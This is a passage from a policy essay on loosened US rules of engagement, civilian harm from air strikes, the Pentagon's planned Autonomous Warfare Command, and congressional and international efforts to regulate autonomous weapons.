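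The effects are hard to measure, partly because the program was still being built when the cuts came and nobody had established how many lives it saved. Three episodes are relevant.

The boat strikes were the first real test of a lawyer's refusal. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at the command in charge of the strikes had doubted they were legal, and that more senior government lawyers had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers had raised such concerns. If the report is right, the procedure worked as designed and the strikes still went ahead, because a legal adviser only gives advice and a government that disagrees can find another lawyer.

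In the spring of 2025, American forces bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen for 52 days. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths, nearly as many as in the previous 23 years of American operations there. The campaign was far more intense than the earlier drone strikes, so the comparison is little help in judging whether each attack was more careless. The Minab strike is more suggestive, because keeping information about civilian sites current was part of the civilian-harm program's purpose. But the database error may have predated the cuts, and a fully staffed program might have missed it too.

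Better numbers are available for an earlier loosening, when the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. The political scientist Neta Crawford calculated that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose about 330 percent between 2016 and 2019. Over the same years, the number of weapons American aircraft released rose about 455 percent, from 1,337 to 7,423. The two counts come from different bodies, but together they suggest that the additional deaths came from additional bombing, and that the average bomb became no deadlier to civilians and perhaps slightly less so. Restrictive rules had apparently protected civilians mainly by preventing attacks, and autonomous weapons would make attacks cheaper.

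### The case for looser rules

Hegseth has argued for years that American rules of engagement get American soldiers killed. In *The War on Warriors* (2024), he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his platoon that they could not shoot a man carrying a grenade launcher until he aimed it. Hegseth told his men to ignore the advice. In a speech to senior officers at Quantico in September 2025, he promised "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters".

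The argument for simple rules has merit, because a soldier who has to think through the law before firing may fire too late. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers in Ganjgal, and officers in a command post miles away denied or delayed the artillery support they called for. Five Americans died. An investigation blamed the officers' negligence, not McChrystal's directive, which allowed fire support for troops in danger. But strict rules encourage that kind of caution in people who are not under fire. Soldiers also die because of restraint, as Iraq's Counter-Terrorism Service found in Mosul. Simple rules are easier to remember under fire, and a soldier who understands them is less likely to break them by accident.

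The claim that lethality shortens wars dates back at least to 1863, when the Union army adopted a code that included the line "sharp wars are brief" and also protected prisoners and civilians. If a harsher campaign ends a war a year sooner, it may spare more civilians than it kills.

Whether harshness shortens a war depends on whether it falls on the enemy's army. Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in 2010 that when foreign forces in Afghanistan harmed two civilians, an average district saw about six more attacks over the following six weeks. The insurgents there needed the population's help, so the finding may not apply to a war between two regular armies. But the United States fought this kind of war for most of the past 25 years, and killing more people did not make those wars brief.

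Soldiers' safety is also a weaker reason for loose rules when a machine does the attacking, at least where no friendly troops depend on it for protection. A military could therefore have looser rules for soldiers under fire and stricter rules for autonomous weapons, and leaders who wanted the same loose rules for both would need a different reason.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the new command at Quantico on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), and its stated purpose is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. At the same battle,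 Henry V's men-at-arms balked at killing their prisoners, and the king gave the job to archers.

The command's plans so far are mostly about speed and cost. The approved mission, as DefenseScoop quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it loses. The project's leaders will judge success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution, though they added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)). In *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026), an official promoting the Army's own new autonomy command said the aim was to make sure the Army "never enters a fair fight".

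The milestones in the November 30 memo include new career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the choice of a commander by January 7. The reported milestones do not include doctrine, legal review or the protection of civilians, but a one-page schedule would not normally cover these, so their absence proves little. The career fields may matter more than the mission statement. They will need schools and instructors, and the studies of West Point cadets and of the brigade in Iraq suggest that what respected instructors and leaders teach makes a difference. The specialists who write target settings and approve launch areas will hold much of the discretion that riflemen used to have. Nobody has yet had to decide what would count as honorable conduct in that job, and if specialists are judged by speed and the cost exchange, the profession will develop around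 those measures.

The memo also says that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So the command may start work before anyone outside the Pentagon has settled its rules.

### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules into the annual defense bill, whose draft it finished on June 10, 2026. Arms Control Today reports that the text accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would turn much of the directive into law. The systems would have to:

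- let human operators supervise them and intervene or shut them down,
- give operators enough data to do so,
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target,
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It proposes a robotics command whose duties would include joint training and writing doctrine, neither of which appears in the Pentagon's published plans for its own command.

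If enacted, these provisions would fill several gaps in the table above. Requiring that a person can always intervene would let someone refuse a strike even while the weapon is in flight, and a legal duty to keep records would make destroying them an offense. Making the directive law would matter most, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The provisions have only cleared committee, however. The full Senate and the House must still agree on the same text and the president must sign it, and negotiators often soften such provisions. The testing office that would have to certify the weapons is also shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds.

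Nor would a statute settle what happens when Congress and the president disagree. The center for civilian protection was in a statute too.

### What other countries might agree

Many governments want international rules, and the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. By November 2026, when the parties met in Geneva for a review conference, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included a plan to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions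 was gone.

The result, adopted on November 21, gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterward whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The United States, Russia, China and Israel had already declined to sign a much weaker declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

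Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the big military powers, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty greatly reduced production and trade, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Treaties, like military culture and company policy, restrain a state least when it feels threatened.

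Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that the organization wants to prohibit some categories of autonomous weapons and restrict others. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) repeated this call on December 3 on the ICRC's blog, which also publishes outside writers.

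A ban of this kind would require a human decision in the attacks where one has mattered most. Nobody could lawfully send out drones set to fire at anyone outdoors after curfew. A soldier who climbed out of a trench with his hands up would surrender to a person, even if that person was watching on a screen. The ban would also spare lawyers and engineers the hardest recognition problems, since a machine that may attack only tanks and radars does not have to distinguish farmers from fighters. But it would leave soldiers inside tanks exposed to attack by machines, and it would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a drone that hunts vehicles into one that hunts people.

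It would not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for propane tanks. The ICRC has recommended a separate restriction for such weapons, which would limit them to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missile launchers, and so rule out gas stations.
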